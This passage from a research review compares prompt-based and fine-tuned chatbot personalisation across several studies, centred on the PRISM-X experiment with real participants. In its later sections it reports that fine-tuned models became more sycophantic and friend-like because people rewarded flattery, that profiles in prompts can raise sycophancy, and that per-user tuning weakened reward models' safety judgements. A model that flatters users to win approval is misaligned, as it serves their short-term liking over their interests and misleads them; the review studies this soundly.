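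This produces a new adapter about 33 times faster than OPPU does. Answers are also fast because the chat model doesn't have to process the person's history. They took 40 milliseconds on average, compared with 67 when the prompt contained a summary and retrieved items, and 462 when it contained the full history. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, computing soft vectors from the user's whole history, some for the person in general and some for the records relevant to the current request.

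In both systems the weights or vectors come from a person's records at the time of use, so the distinction between prompting and fine-tuning is less clear than for OPPU. Someone could presumably correct a wrong fact in the profile by editing the text and generating the adapter again.

### How much data each person supplies

Studies outside PRISM-X have reached different conclusions about whether prompting or fine-tuning personalises better, partly because they had different amounts of data per person. Salemi and Zamani compared the two on the seven tasks in LaMP, a benchmark of people's past writing and ratings, using the 11-billion-parameter model FlanT5-XXL. Putting four retrieved items from a person's history into the prompt improved results by an average of 14.9% over the same model with no user information. Training an adapter for each user improved them by 1.1%, and combining the two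 methods improved them by 16.0%.

Part of this gap comes from a mismatch between the adapter's training and one of the tests. In that test, the model had to guess which of two papers a researcher had cited, which requires knowing the researcher's topics. The history contains only the researcher's own papers, so Salemi and Zamani trained the adapter to write each paper's abstract from its title. The adapter left accuracy at chance (50.6%, from 50.2%), while retrieved papers raised it to 67.2%. On most of the writing tasks, the adapters changed scores little, and retrieval helped greatly only with email subject lines.

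Salemi and Zamani also found that adapters were more likely to help people with longer histories on five of the seven tasks. Retrieval became less likely to help as histories grew, perhaps because the right items are harder to find in a longer history. The paper-title task was an exception for adapters. Among the researchers whose results got worse with the adapter, 17 of 18 weren't the main author of most papers in their history, so the adapter had learned from their co-authors' writing.

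Tan, Zeng and colleagues obtained better results for adapters. They used Llama-2-7B on seven LaMP tasks, six of which Salemi and Zamani also used, and tested only the 100 users with the longest histories on each task. The table orders the tasks by the average number of past items per user. For product ratings, it shows the average error, so lower is better. For headlines, titles and tweets, it shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the person wrote. For the other tasks, it shows accuracy.

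| Task | Past items | No user information | Best prompt | Adapter only | Best with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product ratings (error) | 960 | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| Paper titles | 443 | 0.476 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Citations | 318 | 0.659 | 0.756 | 0.683 | 0.797 |
| Headlines | 270 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| News categories | 220 | 0.787 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.838 |
| Tweets | 121 | 0.527 | 0.577 | 0.539 | 0.581 |
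| Film tags | 56 | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.648 |

An adapter alone beat the best prompt only on the two tasks with the longest histories, and on one of them, paper titles, the advantage was negligible. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that longer histories favour adapters, but it fits what Salemi and Zamani found within tasks. Combining an adapter with a prompt gave the best result on all seven tasks.

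Tan, Zeng and colleagues had already fine-tuned the prompted models in this table on other people's data, with retrieved items or summaries in the prompt. This gave the models an advantage over an ordinary chatbot, so the "best prompt" column shows what prompting can do for a model trained to use such information. PRISM-X's prompted models had no such training. On the other hand, the average PRISM participant supplied fewer ratings than the number of items in any row of the table, which is a reason to expect little from personalised fine-tuning in PRISM-X.

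### Imitating writing and choosing between answers

LaMP can't be used to determine which method suits a chatbot, because most of its writing tasks reward a model for sounding like the user. Someone who writes blunt emails may still want a gentle answer to a medical question. Li and colleagues did not use LaMP, because it contains what people wrote but no comparisons between answers.

Even among imitation tasks, the better method depends on the kind of text. Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT on ten tasks from LaMP and a companion benchmark of longer texts, using Qwen2.5-7B. Across the three classification tasks, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for a prompt containing the full history and 56.8% for OPPU. With at most about 200 users per task, these differences are too small to matter. The methods differed more on the writing tasks. Profile-to-PEFT's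 paper titles and tweets shared more words with the person's own than those from any prompt. But on all three long tasks (abstracts, Reddit posts on a given topic and product reviews), a prompt with a written summary did better. For reviews, the summary scored 0.308 and Profile-to-PEFT 0.247. A review depends on the person's opinions of products as well as their phrasing, and a summary can state those opinions directly.

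In October 2026, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, reported that several established methods did no better than leaving the user out. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on abstracts, headlines and paper titles. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for the larger model:

| Method | Abstracts | Headlines | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 0.395 | 0.158 | 0.412 |
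| Retrieved items in the prompt | 0.398 | 0.152 | 0.428 |
| Summary in the prompt | 0.387 | 0.145 | 0.422 |
| Adapter for each user (OPPU) | 0.370 | 0.159 | 0.398 |
| Shared fine-tuning, history in the prompt | 0.406 | 0.156 | 0.417 |
| MIRROR-F | 0.420 | 0.175 | 0.449 |

MIRROR-F, Lai and colleagues' own method, did best of the six on every task. It keeps the person's history in the prompt and trains one set of weights, shared by all users, to make better use of it. During training, the model writes a draft based on the history. A second copy of the model, which is also given the text the person wrote, calculates next-token probabilities at each point in this draft, and training moves the first copy's probabilities towards them. The model therefore learns from its own drafts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the person's text word by word. Training also rewards the model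 for including important words from the person's text, such as names and technical terms, if they also occur in the prompt or history.

The strongest systems in both tables combine training with user information in the prompt. A company that already stores user summaries could train one model on many users' data to use these summaries, without needing separate weights for each user.

Comparisons based on choices between answers favour fine-tuning more strongly. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how well eight methods predicted which answer a user would choose. Most were reward models built on Llama-2-7B. A reward model with learned vectors for each user, trained by Li and colleagues' method, did best on all three datasets. A separate reward model for each user came second, up to 6% behind. Putting the three most relevant past choices into the prompt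 came last on all three, with accuracy close to guessing.

Dong and colleagues suspect that a seven-billion-parameter model couldn't infer a person's taste from three examples. Ryan and colleagues did get a gain from past choices with a model ten times that size, so this result is probably due more to the weakness of the model than to prompting itself. The datasets also suited fine-tuning, since they contained thousands of choices from each of only five to eight users. In two of the datasets, the users were artificial and perfectly consistent.

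Personalisation helped more when users disagreed more. In P-SOUPS, a dataset in which GPT-4 plays users with opposite preferences, at least one user dissented on every pair of answers, and the methods differed by up to 36%. In the Reddit summaries that real people had judged, users disagreed on 49% of pairs, and a majority vote predicted each person's choices with 81% to 87% accuracy. On these summaries, all the methods except retrieval did about equally well, including a pooled reward model with no user information.

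Li and colleagues also used P-SOUPS, but to test written answers. They trained Tulu-7B, an early open chat model, on choices by six of these artificial users, and GPT-4 judged its answers to 50 instructions per user. The personalised model beat a model trained with ordinary DPO in 91% of comparisons. It also won 70% of comparisons with the original Tulu when Tulu's prompt stated the user's true preference, although its own prompt did not. It lost only for the user who wanted informative answers, winning 48%.

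This result is weaker evidence against prompting than it seems, even though no summary could be more accurate than the true preference. GPT-4 had made the choices in the training data, and it then judged the results by the same descriptions of each user. The fine-tuned model had thousands of examples of which answers GPT-4 labels concise or unfriendly, while the prompted model had one sentence, so part of the 70% probably reflects training on GPT-4's own choices. It would also have been fairer to give the true preference to the model trained with ordinary DPO, because that model had at least seen the same answers.

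### What personalised training can damage

Fine-tuning a reward model on one person's choices can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning, which matter to all users. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained to favour safe and well-reasoned answers and fine-tuned it separately for each user. They tested each version on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is plainly better. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on the two datasets with artificial users, but barely changed after fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries.

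These are scores for a reward model, so they don't show that a chatbot would give dangerous answers, but training a chatbot with such a reward model would discourage those answers less. The likely cause is that a person's choices about tone and length contain no information about safety, so fine-tuning on them can change the weights that encode it. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but user profiles in the prompt produce sycophancy.

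Lai and colleagues report a related problem with imitation. After ordinary fine-tuning on headlines, titles or abstracts, models became worse at writing product and music reviews, which the training had not covered. The decline was smallest with MIRROR-F. Pooled fine-tuning can cause this kind of forgetting too, so the problem comes more from training on a narrow set of texts than from personalisation.

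### New topics and new users

Prompting and fine-tuning fail in different ways when a request is unlike anything in a person's history. Tan, Zeng and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 past items least similar to each request. With one retrieved item in the prompt, accuracy on citations fell from 65.9% to 62.6%. A model with no user information scored 65.9%, and the adapter stayed at 68.3%. Retrieval returns an item even when none is relevant, and here those items distracted the model, whereas the adapter had averaged over the whole history. On tweets, however, prompting with irrelevant examples still beat the adapter (0.543 against 0.528), probably because any tweet gives some idea of how a person writes.

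New users are harder to accommodate with fine-tuning than with prompting. A prompt can use a person's description as soon as they supply it, but soft tokens and ordinary adapters require training on that person's data. Dong and colleagues tried giving each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user, but this was barely better than the pooled model, perhaps because there were only a handful of existing users to match against. A network trained to learn preferences from small samples did much better. With between 30 and 300 of a new user's choices, it came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on that user's full data. The new users were artificial, and real people are less consistent, but most PRISM participants made more than 30 choices.

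Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested people chosen to differ from those in the training data. Averaged over the three classification tasks, Profile-to-PEFT was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for putting the full history in the prompt and 52.8% for OPPU, which was slightly worse than no personalisation. Profile-to-PEFT did best on film tags, but prompts did better on citations and news categories. Training on more users hardly improved Profile-to-PEFT, but training on more varied users did improve it. A company whose users are mostly young programmers would therefore do little to improve its model for a retired man by collecting data from more programmers.

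### Who judges the answers

None of these studies showed personalised answers to the people whose data was used to produce them, and the measures used instead can disagree. Lai and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rate content and style together. The untrained four-billion-parameter model, given no user information, scored 7.72 on abstracts, 3.27 on headlines and 6.57 on titles. Shared fine-tuning lowered these scores to 7.04, 2.88 and 6.35, even though it had increased word overlap on abstracts and titles. MIRROR-F scored slightly higher than the untrained model on abstracts, the same on titles and lower on headlines. A model can thus come closer to someone's wording while its text gets worse in other respects, and measuring only overlap would make this look like successful personalisation.

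Li and colleagues' test on PRISM comes closest to real chatbot use. They trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary DPO and with P-DPO, and gave both models the participants' demographics and self-written preferences as text. GPT-4o then played each participant and chose between the two models' answers. The P-DPO model's win rate was 61.8% with ten shared components, and other versions reached up to 65.8%. Because both models had the same text, the comparison measures what soft tokens add to pooled fine-tuning and a prompt. It doesn't show how well a prompt alone would have done.

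The evidence is also weaker than these percentages suggest. The test covered 76 answers for 20 participants, so the margin of error is about 11 points. Ten of the 20 were absent from the training data and had only generic soft tokens, so any advantage for them can't have come from learning their individual tastes. Li and colleagues also counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models can both score above 50%. When they removed the written information from the P-DPO model, leaving only soft tokens, it scored 51.3%. It won or tied 39 times and lost 37 times, so if more than two of those were ties, it lost more often than it won. On a larger sample of 256 answers for 70 participants, the same version scored 65.4%, again with GPT-4o in place of the participants.

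## An experiment that compared the methods on the same people

In PRISM-X, the people who had supplied the data also judged the answers. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, almost two years after the original study, and 530 took part. They had much more experience with language models by then, with 32% using them every day, compared with 5% in 2023.

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

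- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after preference fine-tuning on everybody's PRISM feedback.
- The personalised model was the same Llama after personalised fine-tuning, with ten soft tokens learned from the participant's own feedback.
- The prompted model had no extra training but received information about the participant in its system prompt.

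Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of the prompted model. Each version used either the 8B or the 70B Llama, and its prompt contained either a demographic description alone or a longer text that included a preference summary.

### How the experiment worked

Participants completed four trials, each on a different kind of subject. Three kinds came from the original study: free choice, values and controversy. The fourth, their emotional wellbeing, was new, so it tested whether the effects of fine-tuning carried over to a subject the training data did not cover.

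In each trial, the participant typed one opening message and saw four answers side by side. Kirk and colleagues gave the models labels such as "Model A" and reassigned them every time. The participant picked the answer they liked most and, separately, the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

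The opening choice is the cleanest comparison because all four models answered the same message. The conversations then went in different directions, so a participant might rank a model highly because its conversation happened to turn to something interesting. But the opening choice rests on a single answer of about 50 words, and the later judgements are closer to ordinary use. Even the later judgements rest on short chats, with about three messages from the participant in each. The whole session included 16 conversations and took 52 minutes on average.

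Each participant judged all four models, so a generous participant raised all four scores together. This makes the comparison between models more precise than if each person had judged only one. The comparison between the two kinds of prompt lacks this advantage because no participant saw both.

### What participants preferred

The table gives first choices as percentages of the trials without technical errors. Choosing at random would give 25%. The other rows show differences from the generic model, or odds ratios relative to it.

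| Measure | Personalised | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice after the opening answers | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| First place after the conversation (odds ratio) | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Preference rating (0–100) | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| How personalised the model seemed (0–100) | +6.99 | +5.54 | 0 | −3.88 |
| Weekly payment | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

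The order is the same on every measure. None of the 95% intervals for the differences in preference rating includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned models scored higher than the generic model or why the prompted model scored lower. The differences are moderate, though. From the full rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimate that the personalised model would beat the generic model in 59% of head-to-head comparisons and the prompted model in 65%, and that the prompted model would beat the generic model in 43%. Ratings by the same person also varied by about 22 points for reasons unrelated to the model or the subject, nearly four times the personalised model's advantage.

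People usually answer carelessly when asked what they would pay for something, because they don't have to pay what they say. Kirk and colleagues therefore told participants that the researchers would pick one of the models at random and compare the participant's bid for it with a fixed cost price. Someone who bid $8 for a model with a cost price of $3 would get it for $3, while someone who bid $3 for a model with a cost price of $4 would get nothing. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding the most they would be willing to pay. They learned in the debriefing that no subscriptions were on offer. The average bid was $2.96. The personalised model's premium over the generic one was about 15% of that, and the prompted model's discount was about 7%.

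Participants' preferences showed less clearly in their behaviour. After seeing the opening answers, they were slightly more likely to write to the personalised model first, and they wrote it slightly longer messages. They liked the prompted model less than the generic one but gave both about the same amount of attention. Ratings and bids agreed on a participant's favourite 72% of the time, but behaviour and stated preferences agreed only 30–39% of the time. A company that tried to learn what people like from how much they type would therefore have very noisy data.

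Participants thought the prompted model was the least personalised of the four, although it was the only one with a written description of the user. They thought the pooled model was more personalised than the generic model, although it had no information about the user. In 79% of trials, the answer a participant found most personalised was also the one they liked best. People probably can't detect personalisation in a 50-word answer and mistake a good answer for a personalised one. A product team that asks users whether its assistant "feels personalised" may mostly learn whether users like it.

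The fine-tuned models did about as well on emotional wellbeing, which the training data didn't cover, as on the subjects it did cover. Their advantage therefore doesn't depend on training on the same kind of conversation.

Kirk and colleagues also compare how many input tokens each method uses. The system prompt with a demographic description took 175 tokens on average and the one with a summary took 581, whereas the personalised model used ten soft tokens. This comparison leaves out the training run that the soft tokens require, which has to include each new user's feedback. A prompt of 581 tokens is only about a page of text, and its cost matters more to a company with many short conversations than to one whose users upload documents.

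### Demographic descriptions against preference summaries

Participants with the demographic prompt rated their model 0.91 points lower than those with the summary prompt (95% interval from 3.71 points lower to 1.90 points higher). First choices slightly favoured the demographic prompt, with an odds ratio of 1.07 (interval from 0.84 to 1.36). The two versions also did not differ detectably in how engaging or personalised they seemed.

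These results don't show that the two prompts are equally good. The data are compatible with a gain of up to about four points from the summary, and a gain of three would be more than half of the personalised model's advantage over the generic one. Even at the favourable end of the interval, the summary version would have averaged about 1.8 points below the generic model across the two model sizes. For first choices, an odds ratio of 0.84 would mean that participants chose the summary version in about 19% of trials and the demographic version in about 16.5%.

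The summary prompt also contained the demographic description, so the comparison measures what the participant's own statement and GPT-4o's summary added to that description. Together they made the prompt about 400 tokens longer, with no detectable improvement. This fits the finding of Ryan and colleagues that a persona in the prompt didn't help a model predict PRISM participants' choices. No version had the instruction to tailor answers without any facts about the user, so the comparison doesn't show that the demographic description was useful, and both prompts could have contained almost nothing of value.

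A footnote in the paper gives a mean rating of 52 for the demographic prompt and 59 for the summary, a gap of seven points, but the detailed analysis finds a gap of less than one. The footnote's labels probably got mixed up, because its two means closely match the averages for the 70B and 8B versions of the prompted model. Participants rated the 70B versions six points below the 8B ones.

Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to score how much the answers relied on stereotypes about the user. At least 99% of the conversations it checked got the lowest possible score, which left nothing to analyse, so the researchers dropped the measure. Open stereotyping was evidently rare, but the distortions that Occhipinti and colleagues measured were small shifts in judgement, which would be hard to spot in any single short answer.

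### How much of the difference is length

All four models were told to answer in around 50 words. Their first answers averaged 262 characters (roughly 44 words) from the prompted model, 306 (51 words) from the generic model and 355 (59 words) from the two fine-tuned models, assuming about six characters per word, including the space. Participants tended to like longer answers, so the prompted model's shorter ones put it at a disadvantage.

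Among answers of similar style, an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the first choice by 1.57. The prompted model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's. That difference in length alone would give an odds ratio of 0.82 (1.57 to the power of −0.44), almost the same as the 0.80 that Kirk and colleagues found.

They made the same check by adding length to their regressions:

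| Measure, relative to the generic model | Prompted | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (odds ratio) | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| First choice, controlling for length | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| First place in ranking (odds ratio) | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| First place, controlling for length | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Rating | −3.61 | +4.33 | +5.78 |
| Rating, controlling for length | −1.96 | +2.54 | +3.26 |

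When responses were equally long, participants chose the prompted model about as often as the generic one. They still rated it two points lower, and the interval for that difference (−3.25 to −0.67) excludes zero. The user information probably did much less harm than the raw results suggest, but there is no sign that it helped.

The adjusted first choices are more reliable than the adjusted ratings and rankings. People keep talking to a model they like, so controlling for the length of a whole conversation removes some of the real difference between the models along with the bias. Controlling for the length of a first answer avoids this problem, because that length is fixed before the participant reacts to it.

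Whether length should count as a bias is also debatable. If people want 59-word answers and a model has learned to write them, it has learned something true about those people. But a company can get longer answers by changing the number in the system prompt, without collecting preference data from 1,500 people. If Kirk and colleagues had asked the prompted model for 60 words, it might have done as well as the generic model. The fine-tuned models' remaining advantage is more interesting because no such simple instruction would produce it.

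### How much of the gain is individual

The pooled and personalised models started from the same Llama model, learned from the same feedback and gave first answers of about the same length, so the difference between their ratings is a good measure of what the soft tokens contributed. Participants rated the personalised model 1.46 points above the pooled one, which is about a quarter of the personalised model's 5.78-point lead over the generic model. The other three quarters came from training on everybody's preferences.

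Even the 1.46 points are uncertain. The personalised model's advantage over the pooled one in first choices was borderline significant (*p* = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons). The ten-cent difference in weekly payments was also borderline. The rankings showed no significant difference, with the personalised model winning an estimated 51% of comparisons against the pooled one (interval 49% to 53%).

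Technical faults complicate the comparison further. In 6.7% of conversations, participants saw an error message in place of at least one answer, and the pooled model had more of these faults than the others. An error on the first turn cost a model about 56 rating points. Kirk and colleagues corrected for this in their main analysis by estimating the penalty and subtracting it. As a check, they also threw out the affected data, in three ways:

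| Data removed | Pooled | Personalised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with errors corrected for statistically | +4.33 | +5.78 | 1.46 |
| Conversations with an error | +5.33 | +6.23 | 0.90 |
| Trials with an error in any conversation | +5.55 | +6.23 | 0.68 |
| Participants who saw any error | +5.79 | +6.20 | 0.41 |

Both models keep their lead over the generic one in every row, but the gap between the two shrinks as the data get cleaner. On these figures, between 7% and 25% of the personalised model's advantage is specific to the individual.

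Kirk and colleagues are more optimistic about the soft tokens. They note that the personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one after they controlled for length, and suggest that soft tokens capture preferences people can't put into words. The first choices give this some support, since the pooled model's lead almost vanished there while the personalised model's did not. But the pooled model, which has no soft tokens, kept its lead in the ratings and rankings, and both models had an odds ratio of 1.19 in the rankings. Most of the lead that remains after controlling for length must therefore come from something both models learned.

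It is also surprising that most participants preferred the model trained on everyone's feedback to the generic model. They came from 52 countries and presumably wanted contradictory things, so pooling their feedback might have produced a bland compromise. Perhaps people's tastes in short answers overlap more than their opinions do. The soft tokens may have had less to add because the pooled model had already learned to adapt to each kind of question, or each person may have supplied too few ratings.

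### What fine-tuning taught the models

To see how fine-tuning changed the answers, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement and unearned flattery. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete content suited to the user's situation, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions.

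The fine-tuned models were more sycophantic, more relationship-seeking and more specific than the generic and prompted ones, and slightly less opinionated. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each of the first three traits, even when length was equal. Opinionatedness made no difference. Multiplying the increase in each trait by its association with ratings gives a rough idea of how much each contributed:

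| Trait | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Implied gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The total is about six points, close to the fine-tuned models' lead of about seven points over the other two in participants' ratings. This calculation treats correlations as causes, so the exact split is unreliable. Still, it suggests that participants mainly rewarded concrete and longer answers, and that flattery was a smaller part of the fine-tuned models' appeal.

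The increase in sycophancy is still worrying because it can grow with each round of training. People reward a little flattery, training makes the model more flattering, and the next round of feedback comes from conversations with that model. There was a similar pattern within single conversations. When a user's message to a fine-tuned model scored one point higher for sycophancy, the reply scored 0.15 points higher, and a more sycophantic reply in turn predicted a slightly more sycophantic message from the user. Kirk and colleagues stress that people in a two-minute test may reward behaviour that serves them badly over months, such as agreement that makes them less considerate of others. Their experiment didn't measure these long-term effects.

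The levels were low in absolute terms. The personalised model had the highest average for sycophancy, at 3.09 out of 10. The scores depend on GPT-5.4's judgement. Kirk and colleagues checked that it gave nearly the same scores when it scored a conversation a second time, but this tests consistency, not whether people would agree with the scores.

The prompted model scored lowest on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. This is hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' finding that a memory profile in the prompt made several models much more sycophantic. Their test was designed to elicit sycophancy, since users asked whether they had been wrong in a conflict, while PRISM-X participants chose their own subjects. The kind of user information may also matter. A description that lists age, education and marital status contains little for a model to echo. Jain and colleagues also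 studied whether models echo a user's political views and values, and according to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, this increased only when a model could accurately infer the user's beliefs.

The low specificity is more damaging to the case for prompting, because a model given information about the user should give more concrete and better-suited advice than one without it. The instruction to be brief left all the models less room for detail, but the prompted model apparently didn't use its extra information to make up for this.

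### What the experiment left out

The generic, pooled and personalised models all had the same plain system prompt, so no participant talked to a fine-tuned model that also had user information in its prompt. The studies by Tan, Zeng and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues got their best results by combining training with information in the prompt. PRISM-X therefore doesn't show whether a company that already fine-tunes its models should also store preference summaries. Adding the summary to the pooled model would have been the most useful fifth condition, because a trained model might have made better use of it.

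The prompting was also basic. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they used small open-weight models and did not optimise their prompts. They expect prompting to work better with frontier models, and they present their result as a finding about smaller models, not prompting in general. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the models behind today's commercial assistants. An untrained summariser wrote the profiles, and the studies of PLUS and POPI found that training the summariser can help considerably. The fine-tuned models, by contrast, had learned from conversations with the same population under the same word limit.

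### Which methods people accept

After the trials, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI. They said whether each would make the AI more useful, whether it would leave them in control, and whether they would be comfortable with it. The table gives their average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated from Kirk and colleagues' regressions.

| Source of information | Useful | In control | Comfortable |
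|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographics | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Psychological characteristics | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 |

Averaged over the three questions, demographics scored 15 points below self-written instructions and chat history 12 points below. People were happiest with information they had deliberately given to the AI for this purpose. They considered chat history almost as useful as their own instructions, so their reservations about it were mostly about control and comfort. This matters for the memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which work largely from past conversations. Letting users read and correct the stored text may address some of these reservations, but the survey didn't ask about that.

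Preference summaries were not on the list. The summaries in PRISM-X drew on three of the sources in the table: written instructions, ratings and demographics. People might accept the use of their written instructions and ratings but still object to a profile that includes inferences about things they never stated, which GPT-4o was instructed to make.

The participants had twice agreed to share personal data and conversations with researchers, so they are probably more comfortable doing so than the average user. The ranking of the methods is likely to be more reliable than the scores. The results do not favour demographic descriptions, which people liked less than written instructions, ratings or chat history and which brought no measurable benefit in the experiment.

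### How well simulated users replaced the participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and self-written preferences. In one condition, GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it held its own conversations with the four models on the same kind of subject, then ranked them.

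They measured agreement between each simulated ranking and the real one with Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / 6

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and 0 on average for random ones. For example, two rankings that agree on four pairs and disagree on two have a τ of 0.33.

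| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row shows the ceiling set by people's own consistency. GPT-4o beat chance but fell far short of that ceiling, even when given the actual conversations. Giving it the participant's real opening message and letting it continue from there did not help much either, and it picked the right favourite in about 32% of trials.

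The results looked much better when Kirk and colleagues combined all the simulated rankings. The models' estimated popularity then correlated with the human results at 0.98 or above in both conditions. Individual errors can cancel out in an average, so a simulator that predicts each person poorly can still get the overall order roughly right. But a high correlation across only four models is easy to get when the fine-tuned and untrained models are so far apart. The most important comparison for a study of personalisation is between the pooled and personalised models, which were close, and GPT-4o got their order wrong when it read the real conversations.

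GPT-4o's rankings also depended strongly on the order in which the models were listed. After its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model highest in 45% of trials and the last-listed one highest in 7%. Real participants chose the model in each screen position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, which stops this bias from favouring any one model, but the bias still makes individual rankings less accurate.

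The simulated users also conversed unlike real people. GPT-5.4 rated their messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness on average, against 7.3 for real people, who wrote in fragments and made mistakes. The simulated users flattered the models far more and often recited details from their profiles. Many raised topics such as remote work or universal basic income, but few if any raised abortion, immigration to the UK or the war between Israel and the Palestinians, as a number of real participants did. The models became more opinionated and more sycophantic in response to simulated users, so a developer who tests a model on them may be measuring behaviour that real users won't see.

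These problems could affect much of the earlier evidence. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge personalised fine-tuning against ordinary fine-tuning on PRISM, the personalised model won about 62% of comparisons. In PRISM-X, where the real people judged, the figure was about 51%. Li and colleagues' test was small and its setup differed, so simulation is not the only possible reason for the gap. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that real users of a personalised tool for writing research reports noticed errors that AI judges had missed.

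GPT-4o with a short written profile is a common simulator but no longer a strong one. Kirk and colleagues point to newer methods that train a model on how real users behave. They recommend that researchers who still want to simulate preferences randomise the order of the answers, start conversations from current news, and calibrate the simulator until it writes more like a person.

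## How the effect changes with model size

PRISM-X tested both kinds of prompt on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Participants liked the 70B model less than the 8B model. This is surprising because larger models generally follow instructions better and know more about the world, which should help them make better use of either prompt.

### The four versions in PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues estimate that participants rated the 70B versions 6.00 points lower than the 8B versions (95% interval 3.20 to 8.80). Participants also picked them less often after the opening answers, with an odds ratio of 0.70 (interval 0.55 to 0.89). Adding up the regression estimates for each version gives these ratings and approximate shares of first choices:

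| Version | Rating (0–100) | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| 8B with summary | 58.4 | 18% |
| 8B with demographic description | 57.4 | 21% |
| 70B with summary | 52.3 | 15% |
| 70B with demographic description | 51.4 | 14% |
| Generic model (8B) | about 59.0 | 22% |

The prompted 8B versions average 1.1 points below the generic model's 59.0 and the 70B versions 7.1 points below, so most of the prompted model's deficit came from the 70B versions. The 59.0 was calculated from a separate regression and averaged over the four kinds of subject that participants discussed. The comparison is rough because the two regressions correct for technical faults separately and give different averages for the prompted versions, 54.9 and 55.4.

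The generic, pooled and personalised models in the main result were all 8B, so the fair comparison is with the 8B prompted versions. At that size, user information had little measurable effect on ratings. The interval for the 8B version with a summary runs from 55.5 to 61.2, which includes the generic model's score. The fine-tuned personalised model still beats prompting, but by about seven points rather than more than nine.

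Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the four versions minimal and pool them in their main analysis. Pooling is reasonable for the two kinds of prompt but less reasonable for the model sizes, because the six-point gap between the sizes is slightly larger than the personalised model's lead over the generic one.

A footnote in the paper, which appears to be mislabelled, gives figures of 59 and 52. These are much closer to the averages by model size (57.9 for the 8B versions and 51.9 for the 70B versions) than to the averages by prompt type (55.3 and 54.4).

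Participants' other ratings followed the same pattern. They found the 70B versions 7.4 points less engaging than the 8B versions and 7.6 points less personalised. The 8B versions seemed about as personalised as the generic model.

The final rankings are less clear. The 70B versions came first less often, with an odds ratio of 0.79, but the interval (0.60 to 1.06) includes 1. This result is consistent with the others, since the interval also includes 0.70. First place is also a coarse measure, because it doesn't change when a model drops from third place to last.

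No participant saw both sizes, so those who rated the 70B model may have been slightly harsher judges. The intervals allow for this. Comparing each person's own ratings of the prompted and generic models would give a more precise estimate.

### Separating size from user information

PRISM-X had no 70B model without user information. To find out how size changes the effect of prompting, one needs a difference between two differences:

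(70B with user information − 70B without) − (8B with user information − 8B without)

The experiment gives scores of 59.0 for the plain 8B Llama, 57.9 for the prompted 8B and 51.9 for the prompted 70B, but none for the plain 70B. If the plain 70B had also scored 59, the prompt would have lowered the larger model's score by seven points and the smaller model's by only one. If it had scored 52, the prompt would have had no effect on the larger model, and participants would simply have disliked its 50-word answers. A score of 52 would be surprising because people usually prefer the larger of two models from the same family, but a 50-word limit leaves a larger model little room to show what else it knows.

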